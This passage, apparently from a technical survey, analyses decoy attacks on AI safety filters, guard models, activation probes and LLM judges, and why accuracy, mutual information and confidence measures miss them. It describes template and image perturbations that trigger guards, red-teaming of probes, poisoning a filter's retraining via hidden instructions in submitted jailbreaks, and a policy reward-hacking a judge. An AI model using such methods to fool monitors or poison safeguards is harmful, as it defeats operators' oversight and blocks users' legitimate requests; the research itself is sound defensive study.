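The newer guards were easier to trigger. Averaged over seven versions of the attack, the success rate was 76% for the first Llama Guard, 90% for the second and 93% for the third. Llama Guard 3 raised few false alarms on the alarming-looking prompts from OR-Bench, so handling awkward but natural requests well evidently doesn't protect a guard against a search for inputs that trigger it.

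Obvious trigger words explain only part of the attack's success. When the researchers excluded a list of toxic words from the search, the success rate on the first Llama Guard fell from 96% to 81%, but on Llama Guard 3 it stayed at 98%. Scanning templates for toxic words would therefore miss these decoys. The attack worked less well on long requests, probably because the extra text was a smaller part of the filter's input.

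Attackers without the weights had less success. They blocked up to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Texts found with Llama Guard 3's weights blocked 66% of requests on Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. After contaminated fine-tuning, a planted phrase made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of requests and GPT-4o 13%.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons about requests. This is doubtful because GPT-4o is not usually considered a reasoning model, and the experiment didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. The experiment also measured the chat model's own refusals, so it doesn't show how a separate guard in front of GPT-4o would behave.

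The researchers tried two defences from work on jailbreaks. One randomly alters each request to try to break the decoy, and the other adds text optimised to counteract it. These reduced the attack's success rate to about 40% at best. They also lowered the filters' detection rate on normal data to below 30% and raised their false positive rate above 10%, which made the filters useless. A better remedy is to check the template, which is stored on the victim's own machine. A person whose requests nearly all fail has good reason to look at it, but software that sends requests unattended could keep failing for much longer.

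### Harmless pictures that trigger guards

The attack described by Shi and colleagues doesn't require access to the victim's machine, since the altered pictures are posted on public websites. But the attacker doesn't know what people will ask about them. A multimodal guard processes the picture and the request together, so an alteration that works with one question may fail with another.

One method alters the picture until the guard outputs "unsafe" for a list of practice requests. With Llama Guard 3 Vision, this worked 96.5% of the time on the practice requests but only 68.7% on new, realistic ones. Other methods ignore the text and alter the picture until the guard's internal representation of it resembles that of one unsafe photograph. The better of two such methods reached 62.2% on the same test.

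A single unsafe photograph is a poor target because its representation also reflects the colours, textures and layout of that particular scene. The alteration has to remain almost invisible, so any part of it that copies one photograph's lighting is wasted. Shi and colleagues instead match many unsafe images at once. Incidental details vary across these images, while the features that the guard associates with unsafe content recur. The objective gives the most weight to the unsafe images that are already closest to each harmless picture, so the picture moves towards the kind of unsafe content that is easiest to reach. A second part of the objective checks that the guard fires on some practice requests.

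The method succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe reference image, 82% with 50, and 85% with 100. The number of practice requests mattered less, and using more than ten brought almost no improvement. The older methods did better than 38% with a single target, so one image doesn't have to perform this badly, but none came close to 85%.

The researchers tested four guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They report success rates of 78% to 84% on realistic requests. Individual results vary more, from about 70% to 86%, depending on the guard, the pictures and the size of the alteration. Using reference images from only one category also let them choose which violation the guard reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled about 80% of the altered pictures as violent crime in one test and as sex-related crime in another. If a service suspends accounts for such violations,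 these labels could harm users more than a refused request would.

All these rates assume that the attacker has the guard's weights, which is realistic for these four guards because anyone can download them. Pictures made for one guard triggered the others less than 4% of the time, probably because the guards use different vision encoders. Shi and colleagues point out that this would suit an attacker who runs a competing service, because the competitor's own guard would keep working. A service with a private guard is also fairly safe from this version of the attack, since pictures made for other guards would rarely trigger it.

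Ordinary image processing makes the alterations only a little less effective. A smaller alteration worked 78.4% of the time on Llama Guard 3 Vision. Compression lowered that rate to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%. The researchers did not ask viewers to compare the pictures, so the evidence that people can't see the alterations consists of sample pictures and a computed measure of visual similarity.

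### Making a probe fire by trial and error

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, showed that an attacker may be able to fool an activation probe without the model's weights or a specialised search. They tested a probe that reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and is meant to flag high-stakes conversations, where a lot could go wrong or a lot could be gained. Its average AUROC was 0.91 on data unlike its training set, close to the figure its original developers published.

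The attacker in their experiments was an ordinary language model with written instructions:

1. The attacker model writes a batch of five conversations that a person would call low-stakes but that might make the probe fire.
2. The probe scores each conversation.
3. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each conversation really is low-stakes.
4. The attacker model receives the results with brief reasons, and writes the next batch.

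This continued for 20 rounds. With GPT-5 as the attacker, 20% of the conversations in the first batch were successful decoys, compared with 88% in the second half of the batches. The 20% seems to come from only about 25 conversations, so it is imprecise, but the increase is too large to be chance. Three weaker attacker models reached only 7% to 22% in the second half.

At the end of each run, the attacker model summarised what had worked. One of GPT-5's successful patterns was to write about a serious subject, such as a financial crisis, while stating clearly that the text was a fictional class exercise. The probe apparently detected the subject and gave too little weight to the statement that nothing was at stake.

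The clearest example comes from a second probe, which reads the smaller model Qwen3-8B and had an AUROC of 0.85. The probe fired on a conversation with almost nothing at stake, in which a user wants to buy a $0.99 brush pack for a drawing app. The licence mentions copyright enforcement, damages and arbitration, but the user only plans to sketch, and the assistant answers that the purchase is safe. Legal language often accompanies serious decisions, but it also appears in the small print of nearly everything people buy online, so it could cause many accidental false alarms too.

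Finding decoys was harder when they also had to fit a realistic setting. When the researchers required decoys for the Qwen3-8B probe to be conversations about medicine, finance, mental health, illegal activity or a misaligned AI agent, GPT-5's success rate fell from about 68% to about 32%. The rate ranged from 3% for the misaligned agent to more than 50% for illegal activity, although each of these figures comes from a single run. The 32% average may be a better guide for a monitor in a specialised product, where a conversation about an unrelated subject would look out of place.

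These rates also depend on the judge, another version of GPT-5, because no person labelled all the conversations. Blandfort and Graham checked some of them and mostly agreed with the judge. One exception was a user's trouble updating the postal address for an investment account, which the judge called high-stakes. Errors like that would hide some false alarms. Other conversations that the judge called low-stakes were arguably emotionally serious for the user, so the probe may have been right to fire. "High-stakes" has no sharp boundary, and some of the disagreement between probe and judge, though not over the brush pack, is probably about what the word means.

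### Training a filter to block harmless topics

An attacker can also change the filter instead of the requests. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attacks Rapid Response, a method companies use to keep their filters up to date. When a new jailbreak gets past the filter, the operator has a language model write many variations of it, adds them to the training data as unsafe examples, and retrains the filter. According to the paper, Anthropic's safeguards are among the systems that use this method.

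The attacker submits working jailbreaks that also contain hidden instructions for the model that writes the variations. These instructions make the model write harmless texts of a type the attacker has chosen instead of rewording the jailbreak, and the operator's software labels those texts unsafe. The attacker does not need to alter the safe examples or the labels.

The researchers trained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples. When poisoned examples made up at most 1% of these, the filter fired on nearly everything in the target group:

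| What the attacker targeted | FPR on the target | FPR on comparable harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% on four other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | 4.7% on average on non-target subjects, across five subject attacks |
| Mentions of ChatGPT | at least 95% | below 20% for two other chatbots |

Without poisoning, the rates for formats and subjects were close to zero. Success ranged from 98% for professional law to 47% for high school biology. Blocking harmless requests regardless of format or subject was harder. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the filter fired on 39% to 50% of the requests in four general collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a clean filter.

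The attack deliberately creates a surface feature for the filter to learn. If the unsafe examples include ordinary conversations that mention ChatGPT, and the safe ones include similar conversations without the name, the name is the easiest way to tell them apart. The researchers found that this close match also helped limit false positives on other requests. When they used harmless texts unlike the filter's safe examples, the false positive rate for requests mentioning Claude rose from 19% to 48%.

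A narrow target makes the attack hard to notice. If 1% of a service's harmless requests concern professional law and the filter blocks 98% of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only about one percentage point. Lawyers would find the service useless, but the operator's dashboard would look almost normal. The attacker turns a whole class of existing questions into false alarms. These questions are not decoys in the usual sense, since nobody wrote or chose them to trigger the filter.

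One defence is to have a model trained to resist hidden instructions write the variations. In the case the researchers tested, this cut the FPR on professional law from 98% to 0%. Another defence, screening the submissions with a language model first, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The researchers used fixed, handwritten instructions and expect that an attacker who adapted them to the defence would do better. They ran everything on their own copy of the method, so the results don't show how many poisoned submissions would get past a company's real checks.

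### What fewer false alarms cost

Raising a filter's threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Huang, Chang and colleagues list this as one reason for an attacker to cause false alarms, because an operator who relaxes an overactive filter makes the next jailbreak easier.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful, and the rates measured on ordinary prompts hold. WildGuard would block all 100 harmful requests and about 1,290 harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 would block 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. WildGuard would therefore refuse about 63 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm being prevented. So many extra refusals would be unreasonable for keeping swear words out of a chat but easily justified for stopping help with a biological weapon.

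This trade-off is not always so regular. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, separately and together, using an automatic search to generate fluent jailbreak prompts against each setup. It also tested 500 harmless requests, 100 matched to the harmful ones and 400 from OR-Bench. The refusals in the table include Vicuna's own, which explains the first row.

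| Protection | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Activation probe on a middle layer | 73% | 26% | 25% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The probe and the added instruction caused many more refusals without stopping noticeably more of these jailbreaks, though the probe did catch 89% of plainly worded harmful requests. The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards to it raised refusals of matched harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, while successful jailbreaks went from 3% to 2%, a difference well within chance.

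Of the 100 matched prompts, the combination also refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, and together these changes caused new refusals. An operator who measured each safeguard separately would have expected a refusal rate of about 60%.

The probe's threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on a different collection of harmless text. On the matched prompts, the probe raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points. A second probe, on an earlier layer, distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it detected harm, which suggests that it had partly learned where a text came from. Whether a threshold achieves its intended false positive rate therefore depends on the harmless examples used to set it.

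Better filters can reduce both errors. Arbiter's F1 score of 95.6% on XSTest implies that it missed about 3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. But XSTest has been public for years, and nobody has shown that Arbiter would resist a search like the one that defeated Llama Guard 3.

An operator could defend against decoys made for one particular guard by requiring two guards to agree before blocking a request. If the guards had different vision encoders, this would stop most of the altered pictures in Shi and colleagues' experiments from causing a refusal, at least until an attacker obtained both sets of weights and searched against both. It would again let more harmful requests through. If each guard caught 90% of harmful requests and their misses were independent, the pair would catch only 81%.

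## Why accuracy and mutual information barely change when decoys exist

Standard test results did little to reveal these weaknesses. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, graded 94.3% of ordinary responses correctly but accepted worthless strings about two thirds of the time. Mutual information measures how much a detector's output reveals about the label. Like accuracy, it is an average over a chosen set of inputs, so it can miss the same weaknesses, and it has some other limitations too.

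### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before learning its value. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For a variable with only two values, which have probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula becomes the binary entropy:

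h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information between Y and a second variable T is the average amount by which learning T reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) = Σ p(y,t) log₂ [p(y,t) / (p(y) p(t))]

Here H(Y|T), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns T. The mutual information is 0 if T and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) if T determines Y.

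For a detector, Y is the label (target or non-target) and T is the output (fires or doesn't). Each formula weights its terms by their probabilities, so you have to choose an input distribution to calculate it, usually the test set in practice. A detector's mutual information therefore depends on which distribution you choose.

### Rare decoys hardly affect an average

Suppose half of all inputs are targets, and a detector misclassifies 1% of targets and 1% of non-targets. The label has 1 bit of entropy. Given the output, h(0.01) = 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, so the output provides 0.919 bits of information about the label.

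Suppose an attacker replaces one input in a million, always a non-target, with a decoy that always triggers the detector. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.0002%, and the mutual information falls by about 0.000007 bits. A test set of 10,000 inputs drawn from this traffic has a 99% chance of containing no decoys.

| Share of all inputs that are decoys | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
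| None | 99.0% | 0.919 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 0.919 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.913 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 98.0% | 0.863 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 89.1% | 0.562 bits |
| Every non-target | 49.5% | 0.005 bits |

Every row uses the same detector on different inputs. An attacker who controls all the non-targets can make the detector fire on 100% of them. Because it also fires on 99% of targets, its output then carries almost no information about whether an input is a target. A tester who uses only ordinary inputs will measure only the values in the top row.

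The change can look small even when the decoys do serious damage. In the earlier monitor example, 10,000 decoys reduced the share of alarms that were real from 8% to 1%. Only 100 of the million inputs were targets, so even a perfect monitor's output would carry only 0.0015 bits per input. The decoys reduced the monitor's mutual information from 0.00084 to 0.00056 bits, a loss of less than 0.0003 bits. An operator who tracked the proportional change would notice a drop of a third, but counting the alarms would make the problem much more obvious.

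There is a general limit on how much rare inputs can affect entropy:

|ΔH| ≤ δ log₂(K − 1) + h(δ)

ΔH is the change in a variable's entropy, and K is the number of values the variable can take. The total variation distance, δ, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of those values, which equals the largest change in the probability of any set of them. Replacing one input in a million gives a δ of at most 0.000001.

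Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, credits this bound to Zhang and gives a short proof that explains its two terms. Sason pairs each draw from the old distribution with a draw from the new one so that the two match as often as possible, and they then differ with probability δ. Given the old draw, learning whether the new one differs takes at most h(δ) bits on average. If it does, identifying which of the K − 1 other values it has takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

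The bound is about 0.000021 bits for the detector's output, where K is 2, and about 0.000023 bits for the label and output together, where K is 4. Mutual information equals H(Y) + H(T) − H(Y,T), and H(Y) stays the same because each decoy replaces another non-target. The mutual information therefore can't change by more than the sum of the two bounds, about 0.000044 bits, whatever the rare inputs are. *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) proves a bound for conditional entropy that leads to the same conclusion more directly.

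Rare decoys barely change entropy even when inputs can take many possible values. A greyscale image with 784 pixels and 256 shades can take 256⁷⁸⁴ values, so its entropy is at most 6,272 bits. Replacing one image in a million would change that entropy by at most about 0.006 bits.

The bound becomes useless once decoys are common. For a yes/no output and a δ of one half, it allows a change of 1 bit, which is the maximum entropy of such an output. Training against a flawed judge can cause a shift this large. In one case, a policy came to answer nearly every question with only "Thought Process:".

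### Two detectors with the same information

Mutual information can also fail to reveal a problem unrelated to rarity. Suppose all the phishing emails in a data set come from one gang, whose software adds the same footer to every message, and no legitimate email has that footer. The footer and the label are then effectively the same variable, so any detector's output carries exactly as much information about one as about the other. A detector that only checks for the footer gets the full 1 bit, and so does one that correctly recognises attempts to steal passwords.

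The footer doesn't have to match phishing perfectly. If 99% of the phishing emails and 1% of the legitimate ones have the footer, the footer detector gets 0.919 bits of mutual information. A detector that looks for password theft and is wrong 1% of the time gets the same score, and collecting more emails from the same source would only confirm that the scores are equal. Yet anyone can make a decoy for the footer detector by pasting the footer into a birthday invitation.

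Jacobsen and colleagues express this argument with the chain rule of mutual information. In their invertible network, the logits, zₛ, and the unused nuisance variables, zₙ, together contain all the information that the input x has about the true label y:

I(y;x) = I(y;zₛ) + I(y;zₙ|zₛ) = I(y;zₙ) + I(y;zₛ|zₙ)

The terms with a vertical bar are conditional. For example, I(y;zₙ|zₛ) is what the nuisance variables add for someone who already has the logits.

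In their digit images, the position of one planted pixel gives away the answer. Ten equally common digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the logits encode only the pixel and the nuisance variables encode only the digit's shape, the logits carry all 3.32 bits and the shape adds no information. But the shape alone could also identify almost every digit, so I(y;zₙ) is close to 3.32 bits too. Ordinary training raises only I(y;zₛ), which is already at its maximum, so it doesn't push the network to use the shape, and the logits can't identify the digit once the pixel is removed.

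### Forcing the logits to use everything

Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to identify the label from the nuisance variables alone. The two are trained against each other. The second classifier tries to get better at this, while the main network tries to make its logits accurate and the second classifier's task impossible. The objective is

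minimise over the network, maximise over the second classifier: −Σ yᵢ log Fᵢ(x) + Σ yᵢ log Dᵢ(zₙ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, Fᵢ(x) is the probability the main network gives to class i, and Dᵢ(zₙ) is the probability from the second classifier. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second rises as the second classifier improves, so the main network can reduce it only by removing class information from the nuisance variables. In practice, the researchers also added a term that encourages the nuisance variables to be independent of the logits.

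Jacobsen and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method under three assumptions:

- on the training data, the nuisance variables contain no information about the label;
- the attack doesn't put any there;
- the logits don't reveal more about the label in combination with the nuisance variables than they do alone.

If all three hold, the logits contain all the information about the label that remains in the input after the attack. The printed theorem makes the stronger claim that the logits contain as much information about the label as the original inputs did, but the proof doesn't establish this. No network could achieve this in general, since an attacker could erase half of the digit. The designer has to assume limits on what the attack can do, but doesn't need to know the particular attack.

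The first assumption did not hold in the researchers' own experiment. On MNIST, the new objective raised the error rate of a classifier that read only the nuisance variables from 0.34% to 27.7%, and the researchers concluded that they had removed most of the label information. But random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to conditional entropy, an error rate of 27.7% means that the nuisance variables still contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information.

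The method did help, and accuracy on ordinary digits barely fell. When the researchers removed the planted pixel, the invertible network's error rate was 34.7% with the new objective and 57.1% with ordinary training. When they shuffled the background textures, the rates were 60.0% with the new objective and 73.7% with ordinary training. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points is larger because the paper compares the new method with an ordinary ResNet, which has a different design.

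Even a perfect result would not rule out decoys, because the guarantee covers what information the logits contain, not how the network uses it. A network could encode both the pixel and the shape in its logits and still classify by the pixel alone. The mutual information would be high, but a 3 with the pixel for a 7 would still be labeled a 7.

### Outputs that follow the attacker's pattern

Some researchers measure the mutual information between a detector's output T and its input X, rather than between T and the label, since this requires no labelling. This measure gives very little information about a deterministic detector, because I(X;T) then equals H(T), which depends only on how often the detector fires. Any deterministic detector that fires on half its inputs gets 1 bit, regardless of which half.

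Suppose an attacker adds the telltale footer to a random half of all emails, phishing or not, and the detector fires on exactly those. Its output then has 1 bit of mutual information with the input and none with the label. High mutual information with the input shows that the output depends on something in the input, but the attacker may have put it there.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, tried to separate the two kinds of dependence. They treat an altered image as the sum of the natural image X and the added pattern N, and split the information accordingly:

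I(X + N; T) ≈ I(X;T) + I(N;T)

Here T is the network's set of class scores. The first part is the natural mutual information, and the second is the adversarial mutual information.

To show why the split matters, they altered 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, so that an ordinary ResNet misclassified them. Each altered image is a decoy for a detector of the class the network wrongly chose. The estimated mutual information between the altered images and their outputs was lower than for unaltered images and their outputs, but well above that between the original images and the outputs for the altered versions. The researchers attribute the difference to the added pattern.

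The split is less well supported than the observation. It omits a term for information that the image and the pattern both carry about the output. The researchers assume this term is small because a prediction is either right or wrong, but attacks normally calculate the pattern from the image. If the image fully determined the pattern, the omitted term would equal the adversarial mutual information, and the formula would count the same information twice. Attacks with a random starting point avoid this extreme case, but the pattern still depends heavily on the image. The estimates also come from neural networks trained to approximate mutual information, so they are better for making comparisons than for measuring amounts in bits.

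Zhou and colleagues then applied the idea by supplementing adversarial training with an objective that raised natural mutual information and lowered adversarial mutual information. For comparison, they also tried raising the undivided mutual information. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Standard attack | Combination of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.4% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
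| With ordinary mutual information raised | 80.3% | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| With the two parts treated separately | 83.4% | 44.8% | 39.3% |

Raising ordinary mutual information made the network worse in every column, which supports the paper's main point. The benefit of the split is less clear, at 2.4 percentage points against the standard attack but only about 0.3 points against the combination, which is less than the variation between runs.

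The method also requires the defender to know the original image and the added pattern separately. This is easy in training, where the defender makes the attacks, but impossible for an input from someone else. Some decoys have no original to separate out, such as the static that fooled digit classifiers or an answer that consists only of the word "Solution".

### When the decoys are in the test set

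One reply to these arguments is that the test set is at fault, not mutual information. If testers include decoys, the mutual information between label and output falls, as the lower rows of the first table show. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, propose measuring robustness this way. They attack a classifier with increasing strength and plot the mutual information between its predictions and the original labels.

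Two versions of a small network classified 1,000 photographs of house numbers, whose labels had an entropy of about 3.2 bits. One version had weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and the other did not. On unaltered images, the predictions carried about 2.5 bits of information about the labels with weight decay and 2.75 bits without it. An attack that pushed every digit towards the next one (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on) reduced this by about 0.5 bits with weight decay and 0.75 bits without it. The version with weight decay was slightly less accurate on clean images but deteriorated more gradually under attack.

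As the attack got stronger still, accuracy fell to zero but mutual information rose again, to its maximum. Every 0 now got the label 1, every 1 got the label 2, and so on, so the wrong label still identified the original digit. Mutual information doesn't depend on which output goes with which label. In the same way, a detector that fires on every non-target and never on a target has an accuracy of 0% and a mutual information of 1 bit.

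Galloway and colleagues interpret the rise differently, arguing that the attack changed the images so much that they really showed the new digits, so the network was right and the old labels were out of date. This is possible, but the same curve would appear if the images looked like nothing at all. They also made images from random noise that the network classified with full confidence. The digits were clearly visible when the network was trained with weight decay, but without it only some were visible, and only faintly. Someone therefore has to look at the images to tell whether they are decoys.

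The reply works well when the testers know what to include. If they add the footer to half of the legitimate emails in the test set, the footer detector's mutual information falls from 0.919 to about 0.28 bits, while the password-theft detector's score doesn't change. But they would have to suspect the footer first, and a network can learn surface features that nobody has thought of.

### The worst case within a fixed distance

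An alternative to choosing test inputs by hand is to calculate the mutual information for the worst distribution in some range. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, do this for a representation g, which is any function that converts an input into a set of features. They define its representation vulnerability as

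RV(g) = the maximum, over all allowed X′, of I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′))

X is the ordinary distribution of inputs. X′ is any distribution an attacker could produce by moving each input by at most a distance ε. For CIFAR-10, the researchers let each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Subtracting the vulnerability from the ordinary mutual information gives the worst-case mutual information, W. If there are K equally common classes, no classifier that uses these features can have an error rate under attack below

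1 − (W + 1) / log₂ K

with W in bits. One adversarially trained network had a W of about 1.56 bits at its logits. With ten classes, this gives a minimum error rate of 23%, so its accuracy under attack could not exceed 77%. Adversarially trained networks actually reached about 50%. For ordinary networks, W was close to zero, which gives a ceiling of about 30%, and their actual accuracy under attack was almost zero.

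With only two classes, log₂ K is 1 and the lower bound on the error rate is −W. An error rate can't be negative, so the bound places no limit on an ordinary yes/no detector. The researchers prove a separate result for two classes, but only for a simple model in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution, as in the phishing detector with 100 weak clues.

Zhu and colleagues also trained features to maximise W without labels. An ordinary classifier using these features correctly classified 14.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.2% for features that maximised ordinary mutual information. Adversarial training of the classifier raised these figures to 31.5% and 15.1%, respectively. Using labels and adversarial training throughout reached 40.5%. The method in the middle row of the earlier table, which is based on this work, did worse than adversarial training alone, so the worst-case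 objective doesn't seem to add much to training that already uses attacks and labels.

To use representation vulnerability, a defender must know how the attacker will measure distance and how far the attacker will go. This suits photographs with imperceptible alterations, but a bare "Solution" is not a small alteration of a real answer, nor is an abstract pattern a small alteration of a digit. The true worst case is also too hard to find exactly. The researchers searched only for ways to alter the images they had, using a method that can miss stronger attacks, so the real W could be lower than their estimate.

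### Measures from research on leaks

Security researchers have other reasons to distrust averages. They study side channels, such as the timing of a person's keystrokes, that may give away a password. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat an example by Smith that shows how mutual information can rank leaks in the wrong order. In one version, the secret is a random 80-bit number:

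- Channel A reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals almost nothing.
- Channel B always reveals the first 11 bits.

An observer of channel A learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of channel B has only about a 1 in 600 billion billion chance of guessing the part of the secret that B doesn't reveal. Yet B looks slightly worse when measured by mutual information, which is 11 bits for B and about 10.2 bits for A.

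Smith's solution uses min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value and so measures how hard it is to guess a secret in one try. The leak is the logarithm of how many times more likely a correct guess becomes after someone sees the output. Maximal leakage, the measure that Issa and colleagues propose, considers every possible function of the secret that an attacker might want to guess and takes the largest such increase. They prove that it has a simple formula:

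L(X→T) = log₂ Σₜ maxₓ p(t|x)

For each output t, the formula uses the input x that makes t most likely, no matter how rare x is, as long as it is possible. In the example, A leaks 77 bits and B leaks 11.

Min-entropy leakage also barely changes when a detector has rare decoys. For the label and output of the detector with 1% errors, it is log₂(0.99 / 0.5), or 0.985 bits. With balanced classes, this is the accuracy on a logarithmic scale. Maximal leakage gives the same number, and decoys that make up one input in a million reduce it by about 0.0000014 bits. Maximal leakage takes the worst case over labels, but the firing rate for each label is still an average over all inputs with that label, so rare decoys have little effect on it.

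Applying the formula to individual inputs is no better. Issa and colleagues show that if each input always gives the same output, maximal leakage depends only on the number of possible outputs. Any yes/no detector that can give both outputs therefore has a leakage of exactly 1 bit. If a tester instead treats decoys as a third kind of input, alongside targets and ordinary non-targets, the leakage rises from 0.985 to 0.993 bits because the output reveals slightly more about the kind of input.

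The underlying problem is that someone protecting a password needs an upper limit on what an output could reveal, whereas a detector's owner needs a lower limit on what its output will reveal under attack. Maximal leakage also assumes a different kind of attacker. It assumes almost nothing about what the attacker wants to learn, but the attacker only observes the output, while a decoy maker chooses the input.

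### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested a different form of mutual information on language models that were trying to game an evaluation. They wanted to grade answers without a reference. Instead of asking a judge model which of two answers was better, they asked it whether the two seemed to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Their score is

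TPR + TNR − 1

TPR is the share of genuine pairs the judge recognises, and TNR is the share of mismatched pairs it rejects. The result is a lower bound on total-variation mutual information, which replaces the logarithm in the usual formula with the total variation distance between genuine and mismatched pairs.

They give two reasons to expect this to resist gaming. First, by the data processing inequality, rewriting an answer can't increase the information it shares with someone else's answer unless the writer adds something new from the source. Second, total-variation mutual information is easier to prove from a limited sample when the distribution is unknown. The provable amount quickly approaches the maximum as the sample grows, while for ordinary mutual information it grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. This second advantage would matter less for a yes/no detector, because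 its output can carry at most 1 bit of mutual information.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini produce faithful and deliberately poor answers in ten settings, including translation, summaries and peer reviews. They then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of letters at regular intervals, changing the format, adding padding, and inserting repeated markers. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for both the new method and ordinary quality grading. The table shows the AUROC for separating pairs of faithful summaries from pairs in which one was poor.

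| Method | Before the alterations | After the alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source question | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Ordinary mutual information, estimated from token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| Quality grading with the original post | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

The same-source question was the most robust, but all four alterations raised its average score by 0.03 to 0.11 without improving any summary. The data processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but the judge can only estimate it and may count a shared pattern as evidence of a shared source. The method also did little better than guessing on peer reviews, with an AUROC of 0.54.

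A high score shows that answers have something in common, but they can still be false. News summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories with invented claims scored 0.62, compared with 0.64 for summaries written by people and 0.70 for faithful summaries written by the model.

The method doesn't need labels or a list of likely attacks, but it assumes that an attacker only reworks an answer and doesn't add material to match other answers. Robertson and Koyejo did not test an attacker who violates this assumption, for example by packing a summary with as many names and figures from the article as possible. They acknowledge that this could raise the score while making the summary worse.

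## Why confidence, entropy and likelihood can pass a decoy as genuine

Averages over a test set don't reflect decoys that the set doesn't contain. An operator can instead score each input as it arrives and discard an alarm if the input looks too unlike the targets in the training data. The score can come from the detector's own output, from disagreement among several detectors, or from a separate model of what real targets look like. All these scores catch some unfamiliar inputs, but a decoy can get a normal value on each of them.

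### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier computes a raw score for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

confidence in class k = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ)

Confidence depends only on the gaps between the class scores. With two classes and a gap of 9, it is 99.99%. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities for a single input.

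A check that discards alarms with low confidence or high entropy catches inputs for which the classifier splits its probability between classes. If the classifier gives a handwritten digit equal odds of being a 1 or a 7, the entropy is 1 bit. The static that LeNet labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence has an entropy of less than 0.002 bits, so the check would discard the real digit and keep the static. The static's entropy is so low because a search that pushes the confidence in one class towards 100% also pushes the entropy towards zero.

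Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly every ReLU network has such inputs. These networks, which include ResNets, pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. If someone takes almost any input x and multiplies all its numbers by a factor α, the confidence in one of the classes approaches 100% as α grows. The proof goes as follows:

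1. As long as no unit in the network switches between passing its value on and outputting zero, every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. The switching points divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line can't leave it and come back.
3. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line. It crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one.
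4. In that region, each class score rises or falls at a constant rate. The rates almost always differ, so the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit.

For example, if two scores are 1 + 0.5α and 2 + 0.3α, they are equal at α = 5, but at α = 50 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make confidence more realistic, only means that α must be larger before confidence gets this high. Similarly, in the phishing detector with 100 features, doubling every feature of a typical phishing email doubles its log-odds from 8 to 16.

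A pixel can't be brighter than white, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped them to legal pixel values. Each of four ordinary networks still classified at least 98.7% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence.

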